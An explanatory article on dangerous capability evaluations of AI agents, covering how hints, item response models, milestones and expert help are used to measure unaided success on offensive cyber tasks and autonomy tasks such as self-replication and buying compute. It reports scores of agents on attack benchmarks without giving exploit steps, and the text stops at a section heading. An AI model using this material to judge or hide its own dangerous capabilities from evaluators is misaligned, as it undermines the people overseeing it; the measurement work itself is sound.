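# Putting hinted and unhinted AI tasks on one difficulty scale in dangerous capability evaluations

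## Hints, difficulty and the item response model

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could do something seriously harmful, such as carrying out a cyberattack or operating without human control. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests on new models. The tests usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Evaluators can test knowledge of biology with written questions. To test what a system can do in cyberattack and autonomy, they mostly use agentic tasks, which the system works on over many steps with tools such as a command line.

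A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to work on an agentic task. A scaffold is software that lets the model use tools. It runs each command the model writes and returns the output, which the model reads before writing the next command. Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write while attempting a task (a token is a word or a piece of one). In a joint exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two models a command line, Python, 2.5 million tokens and ten attempts at each task.

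These settings change results a good deal. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on a scaffold raised one model's success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's best scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one used. The test-taker is therefore a model in a particular scaffold with a particular budget, and any statement about its ability holds for that combination.

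The simplest cyber tasks are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes as exercises often used in cybersecurity training. The agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and find a short string of text, the flag. *Cybench* (2024) contains 40 professional-level CTF challenges. A cyber range is a whole network of computers that imitates a real target. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) includes 8 ranges with 156 internal machines, and 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker can exploit. In the web tasks, the agent starts with an address and has to find hidden pages, work out which inputs they accept and turn one of those inputs into a working attack. In the ranges, it starts from a single entry point and has to gain higher privileges and move from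 machine to machine.

Autonomy tasks cover self-replication and simplified AI research. UK AISI's self-replication tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. These are simplified versions of what a system would have to do to copy itself and keep running.

### Why evaluators give hints

Most agentic tasks are scored as pass or fail, which loses a lot of information. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on ordinary computers, dropped pass/fail scoring because it gives the same mark to an agent that made no progress and to one that did most of the work but missed a final check. In safety testing, the near miss may be exactly what the evaluator wants to catch. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent can demonstrate dangerous capabilities in an attempt that fails.

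Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*. They chose ten CTF challenges of low to moderate difficulty, and in preliminary testing no agent captured the final flag on any of them. They tested only models costing at most $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so this result does not set an upper limit for the strongest systems of 2026. Pass/fail scoring would have given every agent zero, but counting intermediate steps showed partial progress, with the best of their ten models completing 35% of the steps on average.

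Counting intermediate steps is one remedy. Another is to give the agent a hint that contains part of what it would otherwise have to find out, and see whether it can do the rest. Liu and colleagues did this with several systems. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex scaffold, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside networks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%.

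Suppose one evaluator reports 30% with hints for system A, and another reports 15% without hints for system B, on different tasks. Nobody can tell from these figures which system is more capable. In the web results of Liu and colleagues, a single system produced almost the same pair of scores. To compare A with B, an evaluator has to know how much the hints helped and how hard the two sets of tasks were without them. The effect of the hints also has to be measured in a unit that carries over from one set of tasks to another. Percentage points don't carry over, because a hint that adds 17 points to a score of 16% can't add 17 points to a score of 90%.

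### The Rasch model

Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different papers. A total score works well when everybody answers the same questions, but much less well, or not at all, when they don't (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Item Response Theory*). Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and tasks' difficulties together from records of who solved which tasks. Large international school assessments such as PISA use it. The data are a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each task, and a 1 (solved) or 0 (not solved) in each cell.

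An agentic task can be a column in such a table. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, hold that a task of many steps works as a single pass/fail item if it ends with a clear criterion of success. They exclude safety evaluation from their framework, reasoning that the right response there depends on context and values. That is a fair objection to scoring a model's refusals, but it hardly applies to a test where the agent either reaches the flag or doesn't.

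The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960. It gives the chance P that a test-taker solves a task:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, P is 50%, so a task's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of solving it. P rises to 73% when ability is 1 above the difficulty and to 88% when it is 2 above. It falls to 27% when ability is 1 below and to 12% when it is 2 below.

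The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and if one takes their logarithm the formula becomes a subtraction, which is how *lsirm12pl* (2022), a paper on a statistics package, writes it:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, wherever on the scale the test-taker stands. This is the property that percentage points lack.

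Under this formula, a run of failures reveals little about how far an agent's ability falls below a task's difficulty. An agent 3 logits below a task has about a 5% chance of success per attempt and a 62% chance of failing all ten attempts. For an agent 5 logits below, those chances are 0.7% and 94%. Ten failures therefore barely separate the two agents, although the gap between them is large. If a hint made the task 3 logits easier, their chances of success per attempt would be 50% and 12%, and ten attempts would usually be enough to tell them apart.

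A's score of 30% with hints is a logit of −0.85, and B's 15% without hints is a logit of −1.73, so A leads by about 0.9. In the simplest case, every task in both sets would be equally hard without hints, and hints lower difficulty by h logits. A's lead without hints is then about 0.9 − h. If h is 0.5, A is still the more capable system and would solve about 21% of the tasks unaided. If h is 2, A would solve only about 5% unaided, and B is well ahead. An evaluator who doesn't know h therefore can't tell which system is more capable. Real sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, which adds a second unknown.

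### Tasks that discriminate more or less sharply

In the Rasch model the chance of success climbs at the same rate on every task. The two-parameter logistic (2PL) model drops that restriction and gives each task a discrimination, a, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Chen and colleagues write the exponent as d + aθ, which is equivalent, with b = −d/a. If a is the same for all tasks, the model reduces to the Rasch model, which is therefore also called the one-parameter or 1PL model. The table gives the chance of success at three discrimination values.

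| Ability minus difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

If a task has high discrimination, systems whose ability is below its difficulty nearly always fail and those above it nearly always pass. When discrimination is low, many outcomes depend on something other than ability, perhaps luck in which file the agent opens first.

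Under the Rasch model, a task that is harder for one system is harder for every system, but under the 2PL model the order can change between systems because tasks can differ in discrimination. For example, suppose a gate-like task has b = 1 and a = 2, and a noisy task has b = 0 and a = 0.5. A system with an ability of −1 solves the gate-like task 2% of the time and the noisy one 38% of the time. For a system with an ability of 3, the figures are 98% and 82%, so the task with the higher b is now the easier one. Discrimination also changes the effect of a hint. A hint that lowers b by 1 raises the log-odds of success by a, which is 0.5 logits on the noisy task and 2 logits on the gate-like one. An evaluator who wants a single figure for the effect of a hint therefore has to specify whether the hint changes b or the log-odds by a constant amount.

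Chen and colleagues also give a three-parameter model, which adds a minimum success probability to account for lucky guesses. This matters for multiple-choice questions but hardly at all for flags, which an agent has almost no chance of guessing.

### The arbitrary zero point

These formulas depend only on the difference between θ and b, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Data therefore cannot show where the zero point belongs, and analysts choose it by convention. Chen and colleagues describe the common choice of setting the average ability to 0 and the variance of ability to 1. Setting the average difficulty to 0 works just as well.

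Setting the average task difficulty to 0 is harmless within a single test, but it can mislead an analyst who compares two tests. Suppose that the same systems attempt the same tasks with and without hints, that the hints make every task 1.5 logits easier, and that an analyst fits a Rasch model to each batch of results separately, with the average difficulty set to 0 both times. Every task then gets the same difficulty in both fits, and every system's estimated ability is 1.5 logits higher with hints. Setting the average ability to 0 instead would correctly show the hinted tasks as 1.5 logits easier, but only because the same systems took both tests.

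When two evaluators test different systems on different tasks, their ability scores can't be compared. A score of 0.8 on either scale means 0.8 above that scale's own average, and the two averages are unrelated. Linking the scales requires a task or system common to both tests.

The size of the unit in the 2PL model is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. Some texts put a constant of 1.702 in the exponent, as *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) notes, so discriminations from two analyses may differ by that factor for reasons unrelated to the tasks.

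### One ability, and independent outcomes

IRT is attractive for comparing hinted and unhinted results because of a property that Truong and colleagues call invariance. If the model is right, a task's difficulty doesn't depend on which systems attempted it, and a system's ability doesn't depend on which tasks it was given. They describe invariance as an aspiration, and warn that it fails and ability estimates become biased when the model's assumptions are false. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) lists three assumptions for the 2PL model. One is that the chance of success rises with ability, which few people would dispute for a cyber task, but the other two need more care.

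The model uses a single number for each system to account for its chances of success on every task. Truong and colleagues adopt this as a deliberate simplification and say that AI capabilities have many dimensions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for careful checks that one ability mainly drives the results before anyone relies on such a model. A single number can still be a decent summary if systems that are better at one skill also tend to be better at the others, but whether this holds in cyber and autonomy testing is an empirical question.

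This assumption is especially doubtful for hints. In a web task, a hint that names the vulnerable page removes the need to search for it but leaves the system to exploit it, and Liu and colleagues use one of their hint levels for this purpose. Such a hint helps a system that searches badly and exploits well far more than one with the opposite profile, so h is not the same for every system.

The remaining assumption, local independence, is that once a system's ability is given, knowing its outcome on one task doesn't help predict its outcome on another. A system with a 73% chance on one task and an 88% chance on another should solve both 64% of the time, the product of the two. Estimation depends on this assumption because the software multiplies the probabilities of all the outcomes in the table and searches for the abilities and difficulties that maximize the product.

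Agentic tests can easily violate this assumption. If an agent can reach the second flag in a network only through the first, missing the first means missing the second, whatever the agent's ability. UK AISI measured each flag in isolation in its published cyber range results, which removes this dependence. The hinted and unhinted versions of one task probably violate the assumption too. An agent that happens to know the software on the target machine will do better on both versions than its general ability predicts, and a bug in the task will make it fail both. An analyst who enters them as two independent results partly counts the same evidence twice and ends up too sure of the estimate. The dependence is even stronger if the evaluator adds the hint mid-run, when the agent is stuck, because the hinted attempt then starts from whatever the agent had already found.

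## How evaluations give hints and what the hints change

In most cyber benchmarks that use hints, the builders write the hints in advance and put them in the instructions, so every system starts with the same text and gets no extra help if it gets stuck. Each fixed amount of extra information is a hint level. The levels run from no hints, where success counts as unaided, to the most hints.

A hint can narrow the search, for instance by naming the page of a website that has a flaw, or supply knowledge, such as the type of flaw to expect. It can also give a plan that lists the steps of an attack in order, or complete part of the work by including code that already carries out some of the steps. Real hints often combine these kinds of help, which makes it hard to tell which one made the difference.

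### Adding information about a known flaw

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 flaws that the maintainers of 188 widely used software projects had already repaired. To solve a task, the agent has to write an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The four levels differ only in what the agent receives:

- Level 0: the source code of the old version.
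- Level 1: also a short description of the flaw, which usually covers its approximate location, type and cause.
- Level 2: also the record of function calls from a crash, which shows the lines of code involved.
- Level 3: also the repair and the repaired source code.

Level 1 is the main setting, so CyberGym's headline scores are hinted scores. Wang and colleagues ran one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at every level. It reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at Level 0 and about 9.4% at Level 1, and did much better at Levels 2 and 3 than at Level 1.

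A model that had read about a flaw during training would already have the information in the hint. Wang and colleagues therefore looked separately at 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The model reproduced 5 of these at Level 0 and 8 at Level 1. The Level 0 rate is again 3.5%, so memory probably doesn't explain the model's unaided score.

Part of the gap between Levels 0 and 1 reflects the scoring rule more than the agent's skill. At Level 0 the agent may look for any flaw, but it scores only if it hits the one that the repair fixed. If it finds a different real flaw, the repaired version usually crashes too and the attempt fails. Over the whole evaluation, agents' inputs crashed repaired versions 759 times. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the source code of 431 current projects and accepted any flaw, it found 22 that nobody had reported. The Level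 1 description both helps the agent find a flaw and identifies the one that the grader will accept. An evaluator who treats the whole gain as help with hacking will overestimate that help.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which level is the natural one. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses Level 1 as the most realistic, because it resembles the position of a developer who has the code and a bug report, and treats the extra information in Levels 2 and 3 as leaks of the solution. Wang and colleagues defend Level 3 by pointing out that attackers routinely study published repairs to attack machines whose owners haven't installed them. Such an attacker already has the repair, so Level 3 is arguably the unaided condition for that threat. What counts as a hint therefore depends on what the attacker in the evaluator's scenario would already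 know.

Evaluators can also take hints away. Wang and colleagues reported a best result of 22.0% at Level 1. The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that agents have since saturated that level, and that some of the remaining failures come from defects in the test. Vals AI builds part of its CyberBench benchmark on CyberGym's method but leaves out the description of the flaw, which makes the same kind of task harder with little extra work.

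*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) varied information in a similar way, using 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards to the people who reported them. In the "No Info" setting, the ordinary Detect task, the agent has to find a flaw in a real system without being pointed to one. The next setting adds the general class of weakness. The Exploit task gives the most information: the details of one flaw, the check the attack must pass, and anything else the agent needs to write the attack. Success rose with information. OpenAI's o3 model in the Codex scaffold solved 12.5% of the Detect tasks and 47.5% of the Exploit tasks, with up to three attempts at each.

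The eight agents scored between 32.5% and 67.5% on Exploit but no higher than 12.5% on Detect, so the hinted tasks distinguished between them far better. Zhang and colleagues expect the low-information settings to become more useful for telling agents apart once agents saturate the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a scaffold that Zhang and colleagues built, was the best at Exploit, while o3 in Codex was the best at Detect. But 12.5% of 40 tasks is only five successes, so o3's lead in the unaided setting could be luck.

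### Where agents get stuck in web and network attacks

In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues followed CyberGym's design but used three levels, with different hints for web and network tasks. On the web tasks, an agent at Level 0 has only the address of the application. Level 1 adds the addresses within it that contain flaws, and Level 2 adds the type of each flaw. On the network tasks, an agent at Level 0 knows only the entry points. Level 1 adds the layout of the network, and Level 2 adds specific vulnerabilities and other hints, such as where a password has leaked.

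Each system made three attempts, with a limit of 150 steps on web tasks, 500 on network tasks and two hours on either. The table gives the average success rate over the three attempts.

| System | Web, Level 0 | Web, Level 1 | Web, Level 2 | Network, Level 0 | Network, Level 1 | Network, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
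| Qwen 3.7 Max (Qwen Code) | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.1 (Claude Code) | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Claude Code) | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| Kimi 2.6 (Kimi Code) | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.5's improvement on the web tasks came from the list of vulnerable addresses. The other systems show roughly the same pattern, with DeepSeek as the main exception. Liu and colleagues also report a best-of-three score, which counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts solved it. On that measure, the six systems gained an average of 12.12 percentage points from the addresses and 3.33 more from the types of flaw.

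Finding the vulnerable page is therefore a large part of what makes web tasks hard for agents. Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the failed runs, in which agents often stayed on surface pages and common routes. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Search is not the only obstacle, though, because even when GPT-5.5 was given both the address and the type of flaw, it missed two thirds of the flaws in an average attempt.

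The small gain from the second web hint may be partly due to the instructions, which at every level list types of flaw that count and the effect the agent has to demonstrate for each. An agent at Level 1 therefore already has a list of types to try on each page, and the Level 2 hint only identifies the right one.

On the network tasks, the pattern of gains was reversed. The average best-of-three score did not change (0.00 points) when agents received the layout, but rose by 13.42 points when they received the specific weaknesses. Small gains and losses from the layout cancelled out: three systems scored exactly the same with it as without it, Qwen gained, and DeepSeek and Kimi lost. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/41, which implies 41 targets, so no system gained or lost more than three. Results also varied a lot between attempts, so a modest benefit from the layout could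 easily go undetected.

Still, a map may help so little because 113 of the 156 machines in the ranges are decoys that play no part in the attack, and a map doesn't show which ones they are. Liu and colleagues saw agents waste many steps on machines with no weakness. They also saw agents break into a company's internal wiki but fail to search it for the passwords that would have taken them further. The Level 2 hint helps with both problems, since it identifies the weak machines and can reveal where passwords are. Because it does several things at once, the results can't show which of them produced the 13 points.

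The levels are also cumulative, so no agent ever learned the type of a flaw without its address. The 3.33 points therefore measure how much the type helps an agent that already knows the page. The type might help an agent that is still searching more, or not at all. Finding out would require a run with the hints in the opposite order or with the type alone.

A step limit probably increases the effect of any hint that shortens the search. An agent that doesn't have to look for the page can use all 150 steps on the attack, while an unaided agent might find the page if it had more steps. Liu and colleagues accept that longer budgets could raise success rates. The list of addresses also identifies the flaws that count, as the description does in CyberGym. Agents in AgentCyberRange sometimes reported real flaws that weren't on the benchmark's list, including an unknown one in a popular program,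 but these didn't count toward the main score.

The same hint helped some systems much more than others. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 28.2% of the web flaws in at least one of its three attempts, and DeepSeek found 18.2%. At Level 2 both found 43.6%, although GPT-5.5 remained well ahead on the average attempt. Which system gained most can depend on the scale. The list of addresses added 16 percentage points to GPT-5.5's average and 9 to Kimi's, but Kimi's score quadrupled while GPT-5.5's doubled, and Kimi also gained more in logits. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on the network tasks need extra caution because Liu and colleagues left out 12 runs in which it refused to continue for safety reasons.

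### Plans and partial solutions

An agent that knows where a flaw is still has to decide what to do about it, but with some hints it no longer has to make that decision. In Cybench's unguided mode, the agent gets the task description and starter files and has to find the flag on its own. In the subtask-guided mode, it works through a series of questions, each with an answer that the evaluator can check. For example, a question about which file holds a password reveals that the file exists and matters, but the agent still has to find it.

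Guided runs on Cybench produce two scores, the share of whole tasks the agent solved and the share of subtasks it solved. The subtask score gives partial credit, but the subtask questions are also hints, so the score measures how far an agent gets with guidance, not how far it would get alone. Scoring the agent on milestones it never sees would measure partial progress without giving hints.

OpenAI has given some models an explicit plan as a hint. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the safety testing of that model, covers five cyber range scenarios in two versions. In the normal version, the model receives the goal and a login key. The hinted version adds a rough plan for reaching the goal. OpenAI ran each scenario 30 times.

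The main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of the five scenarios without the plan and occasionally solved two of the easier ones with it. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better. It solved one easy scenario twice without the plan and consistently with it, and the plan also helped it succeed in three scenarios that it had never solved alone. OpenAI suggests that the two models' results differ because of how they build their solutions, since the larger one typically made shorter runs. If so, the larger model's low scores reflect its persistence as well as its skill, and a plan doesn't necessarily make a model more persistent.

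The size of the hint's effect is hard to work out from OpenAI's figures because the two versions use different measures. The score without hints is the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, while the score with hints is the chance that a single attempt does. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of single attempts without hints and in 40% when given a plan as a hint. OpenAI's method would give it 46% without the plan and 40% with it, so the plan would appear to have made the model worse. Measuring a hint's effect requires using the same number of attempts with and without it.

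Earlier tests gave models even more help. OpenAI reported in its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini that neither model could solve either of its two range scenarios without the solver code, a program that carries out the attack. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI had dropped this setting because it made the task too easy. An agent that receives a complete solution only has to run it, so its success reveals almost nothing about what it could do alone.

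The unaided scores of zero date from 2025. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a later OpenAI model solved 7 of 11 long, multi-stage attack scenarios. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. These results show that unaided success on long attacks is now often high enough to measure directly. They come from different ranges than OpenAI's, so they can't be used to measure how much any one scenario has changed. Hints remain useful in cases like the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, which GPT-5.5 never completed.

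### A hint for an agent that manages people

Autonomy tests provide less evidence about the effect of hints. In one of OpenAI's tests of whether models could speed up AI research, models try to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff. OpenAI reports that o3 scored 44% with hints written by people, but it gives no score without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the hints contributed.

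Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, did make the comparison. In their task, an agent manages two simulated workers in Cairo over chat and has two shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to get as many USB desk lamps built and delivered as it can. They didn't design Memphis as a safety test, but an AI system operating without human control might well have to direct people and money over several days.

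The simulation is based on a real attempt in October 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol managed two human workers for five shifts and ended up with two lamps. A second copy of the model plays the workers, shops and city, using facts and mishap rates from that attempt.

The hint is a page of notes "left by a previous project manager". It names the part of the city where shops sell electronic parts and explains that their staff usually know an electrician who can do the wiring. It also lists earlier managers' mistakes, such as turning down ready-made stands as too expensive and ordering the wiring too late. The page supplies knowledge and a good part of a plan, but the agent still has to do all the organising.

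Ahmed and Khalil ran Sol on five versions of the simulated city, once with the hint and once without it on each. Sol averaged 1.0 lamp without the hint (95% interval 0.0 to 2.6) and 9.2 with it (7.4 to 11.2), so even five pairs of trials leave little doubt that the hint helped. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with three trials per version and condition, averaged 2.2 lamps without the hint and 4.6 with it.

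Setting a pass mark turns a count of lamps into a pass or a fail. Ahmed and Khalil describe a reference plan that delivers nine lamps. If nine is the pass mark, Sol passed 0 of 5 trials without the hint and 3 of 5 with it, and Opus went from 0 of 15 to 3 of 15.

Sol may have gained so much more partly because Ahmed and Khalil wrote the hint around Sol's mistakes and revised it twice after watching Sol work. Opus failed mostly because it lacked stands. The hint includes a warning that stands are scarce but no advice on where else to look, and Opus often left whole districts unsearched. The two agents also worked in different scaffolds, and Sol was both the simulator and the grader, so the hint may not account for the whole difference.

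Evaluations that give hints generally risk fitting them to one system. Evaluators naturally write hints after seeing an agent fail, and such hints will make that agent look better than it is. AgentCyberRange has less of this problem on its web tasks, because the flaw locations and types given in its hints come from the benchmark's own records.

The Opus trials also show that five pairs of trials can be too few to measure a hint's effect. Ahmed and Khalil ran three rounds of five pairs each. The average gain was 0.0 lamps in the first round, 4.6 in the second and 2.6 in the third. An evaluator who had stopped after the first round would have concluded that the hint did not help Opus.

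Ahmed and Khalil also meant the hint to show that the task was possible. When every agent fails a task, the cause may be a bug in the task. If an agent succeeds with a hint that leaves the rest of the task unchanged, the evaluator can rule out most such bugs.

### Why "Level 1" has no fixed meaning

Benchmarks number or name their levels in similar ways, but the contents differ a great deal.

| Test | Lowest level | Next level | Highest level |
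|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Source code | Description of the flaw | Crash record, repair and repaired code |
| AgentCyberRange, web | Address of the application | Addresses that contain flaws | Type of each flaw |
| AgentCyberRange, networks | Entry points | Network layout | Specific vulnerabilities and other hints |
| BountyBench | Code and running system | Class of weakness | Details of one flaw and what the attack needs |
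| Cybench | Task description and files | Guiding questions | (no further level) |
| OpenAI's ranges | Goal and login key | Rough plan | Solver code, since dropped |

At Level 1 in CyberGym, the agent usually learns roughly where the flaw is, what type it is and what causes it. That is at least as much as an agent learns at Level 2 on AgentCyberRange's web tasks. The CyberGym agent can also read the source code, while the AgentCyberRange agent sees the application only from outside. In AgentCyberRange, Level 1 hints raised scores by 12 points on web tasks but did not raise them on network tasks. Hints also vary within a level, as half of CyberGym's descriptions have 24 words or fewer, but a few have as many as 158.

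Evaluations also differ in how much help they give at their lowest hint level, so two evaluators can both report unaided success when their agents had different amounts of help. OpenAI's unaided models start with a login key, and BountyBench agents get user logins where the task calls for them. AgentCyberRange's network instructions give general advice at every level, including Level 0, to examine the entry points, take over a first machine, move inward from there and repeat. OpenAI might well have counted some of that advice as a hint.

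A level number only ranks hints within one set of tasks. A hint's length or information content in bits doesn't reliably show how much it helps, because a detailed network map may be of no use to an agent that can't tell which machines matter. To measure how much a hint helps, an evaluator has to run the same systems on the same tasks with and without it, with the same budget and number of attempts.

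## Milestones and expert help counted in bits

To measure a hint's effect, an evaluator needs some successes without it. If every unaided attempt fails, the measured success rate is zero and its log-odds are minus infinity, so the evaluator can't calculate a meaningful difference. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate an agent's chance of unaided success from attempts in which it had help. In the milestone method, the agent starts partway through the task. In the expert best-of-N method, a person chooses the agent's next move from several that the model suggests, and the evaluator counts the help in bits. Later that year, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, using tasks whose real success rates they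 could measure.

Phuong and colleagues first ran whole attempts. If the agent never succeeded, they moved to milestones, and they called in the expert for milestones that it never passed.

### Multiplying step success rates

A milestone is a checkable intermediate step of a task. For each one, the evaluator sets up the environment as it would stand if the agent had just passed the milestone before, runs the agent several times from there, and records how often it passes. Phuong and colleagues took these starting states from a solution written by a person. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the step success rates:

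P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × … × P(Mn | Mn−1)

Here P(M2 | M1) is the chance that the agent passes the second milestone once it has passed the first. If an agent passes three milestones at rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.10.

The method helps most when success is rare. An agent with a 20% chance at each of five milestones would finish the whole task about once in 3,125 attempts, so an evaluator who ran the whole task 100 times would most likely see only failures. A hundred attempts at each milestone would produce about 20 successes per milestone, enough to estimate the product of the five success rates to within a factor of two or three. Højmark and colleagues prove that, if the agent has to pass every milestone in order, this product never varies more between evaluations than a success rate from the same number of whole attempts.

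Multiplying milestone success rates can also turn a few failures into a very low estimate. Google DeepMind's task "Implement paper" had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Phuong and colleagues' upper limit for the chance that a complete attempt succeeds was below 1 in 2,700. Their Bayesian calculation treats all success rates for a step as equally likely at the outset and leaves a 2.5% chance that the true figure is above the limit. The same calculation for forty failed attempts at the whole task gives an upper limit of about 9%, more than 200 times as high. The difference comes entirely from assuming that the agent has to pass all four milestones and that its chances of passing them multiply.

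### Why the product comes out too low

Højmark and colleagues assembled ten tasks, some adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The tasks had between two and eight milestones, and each step depended on the result of the one before, which should have favoured the method. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 attempted four. The researchers ran 100 whole attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each milestone, starting the later milestones from states the model had reached itself. They graded the whole attempts both strictly, requiring every intermediate answer to be right and in order, and leniently, checking only the final answer.

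| Task (number of milestones) | Milestone product | Whole attempts, strict | Whole attempts, final answer only | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script (2) | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program (2) | 36.4% | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace (2) | 17.6% | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 66.6% | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa (3) | 31.7% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
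| Scavenger hunt (5) | 39.2% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales (2) | 76.9% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square (3) | 24.8% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume (2) | 55.6% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Double then double (8) | 95.2% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

Under strict grading, the product was a good estimate, and only one task's measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, the product was too low on all ten tasks, and seven measured rates fell outside the interval. Two of those seven, for marathon pace and Collatz sequence, were outside it by less than two percentage points. With 100 attempts, the measured rates are uncertain by about four points, so those two are weak evidence against the estimate. The gaps for scavenger hunt, food sales and freon volume are far too big to be due to chance.

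An evaluator can't correct the product by adding a constant, because the error differs between tasks. On the logit scale, the product is too low by about 0.2 for the debugging program task and by about 2.1 for the freon volume task, and the evaluator couldn't have told from the milestone results which error was larger.

The main cause is that milestones describe one route to the goal, while agents find others. In the scavenger hunt, GPT-4o got the final answer right in 79% of attempts but every intermediate answer right in only 46%, so it finished the task without meeting all the milestones in a third of attempts. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large codebase, where a programmer could sensibly start with any of several bugs. If an agent succeeds by the evaluator's route in 10% of attempts and by other routes in a further 15%, its real success rate is 25%. Højmark and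 colleagues expect the problem to get worse as tasks become more complex, because a fixed list of milestones will cover a smaller share of the possible solutions.

Even with a single route, the product can be too low if an agent tends to pass or fail all the steps together. Suppose a task has two milestones. In half of its attempts, an agent starts with a correct idea of how the target works and passes both, and in the other half it fails both. Tested on each milestone separately from a fresh start, it passes half the time, so the product is 25%, but it completes the whole task 50% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of this kind to show why average success rates at each milestone aren't enough. The same failure of local independence makes hinted and unhinted attempts at one task hard to combine.

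The starting states can bias the estimate in either direction. On the agent script task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, all with poor code, and continuing from that code produced the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, above the true rate. Neither kind of starting state is obviously right.

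A low success rate per attempt is also weak evidence that an agent will fail if it can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the "Implement paper" results to calculate how many tries an agent could have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. A try is one attempt at one milestone. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed. Keeping progress seems the more realistic assumption for many autonomy tasks, since an agent that has opened a cloud account usually still has it after a later step fails. Both limits also assume that the agent does no better from states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones, which forty failures from prepared states can't confirm.

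### Expert help in bits

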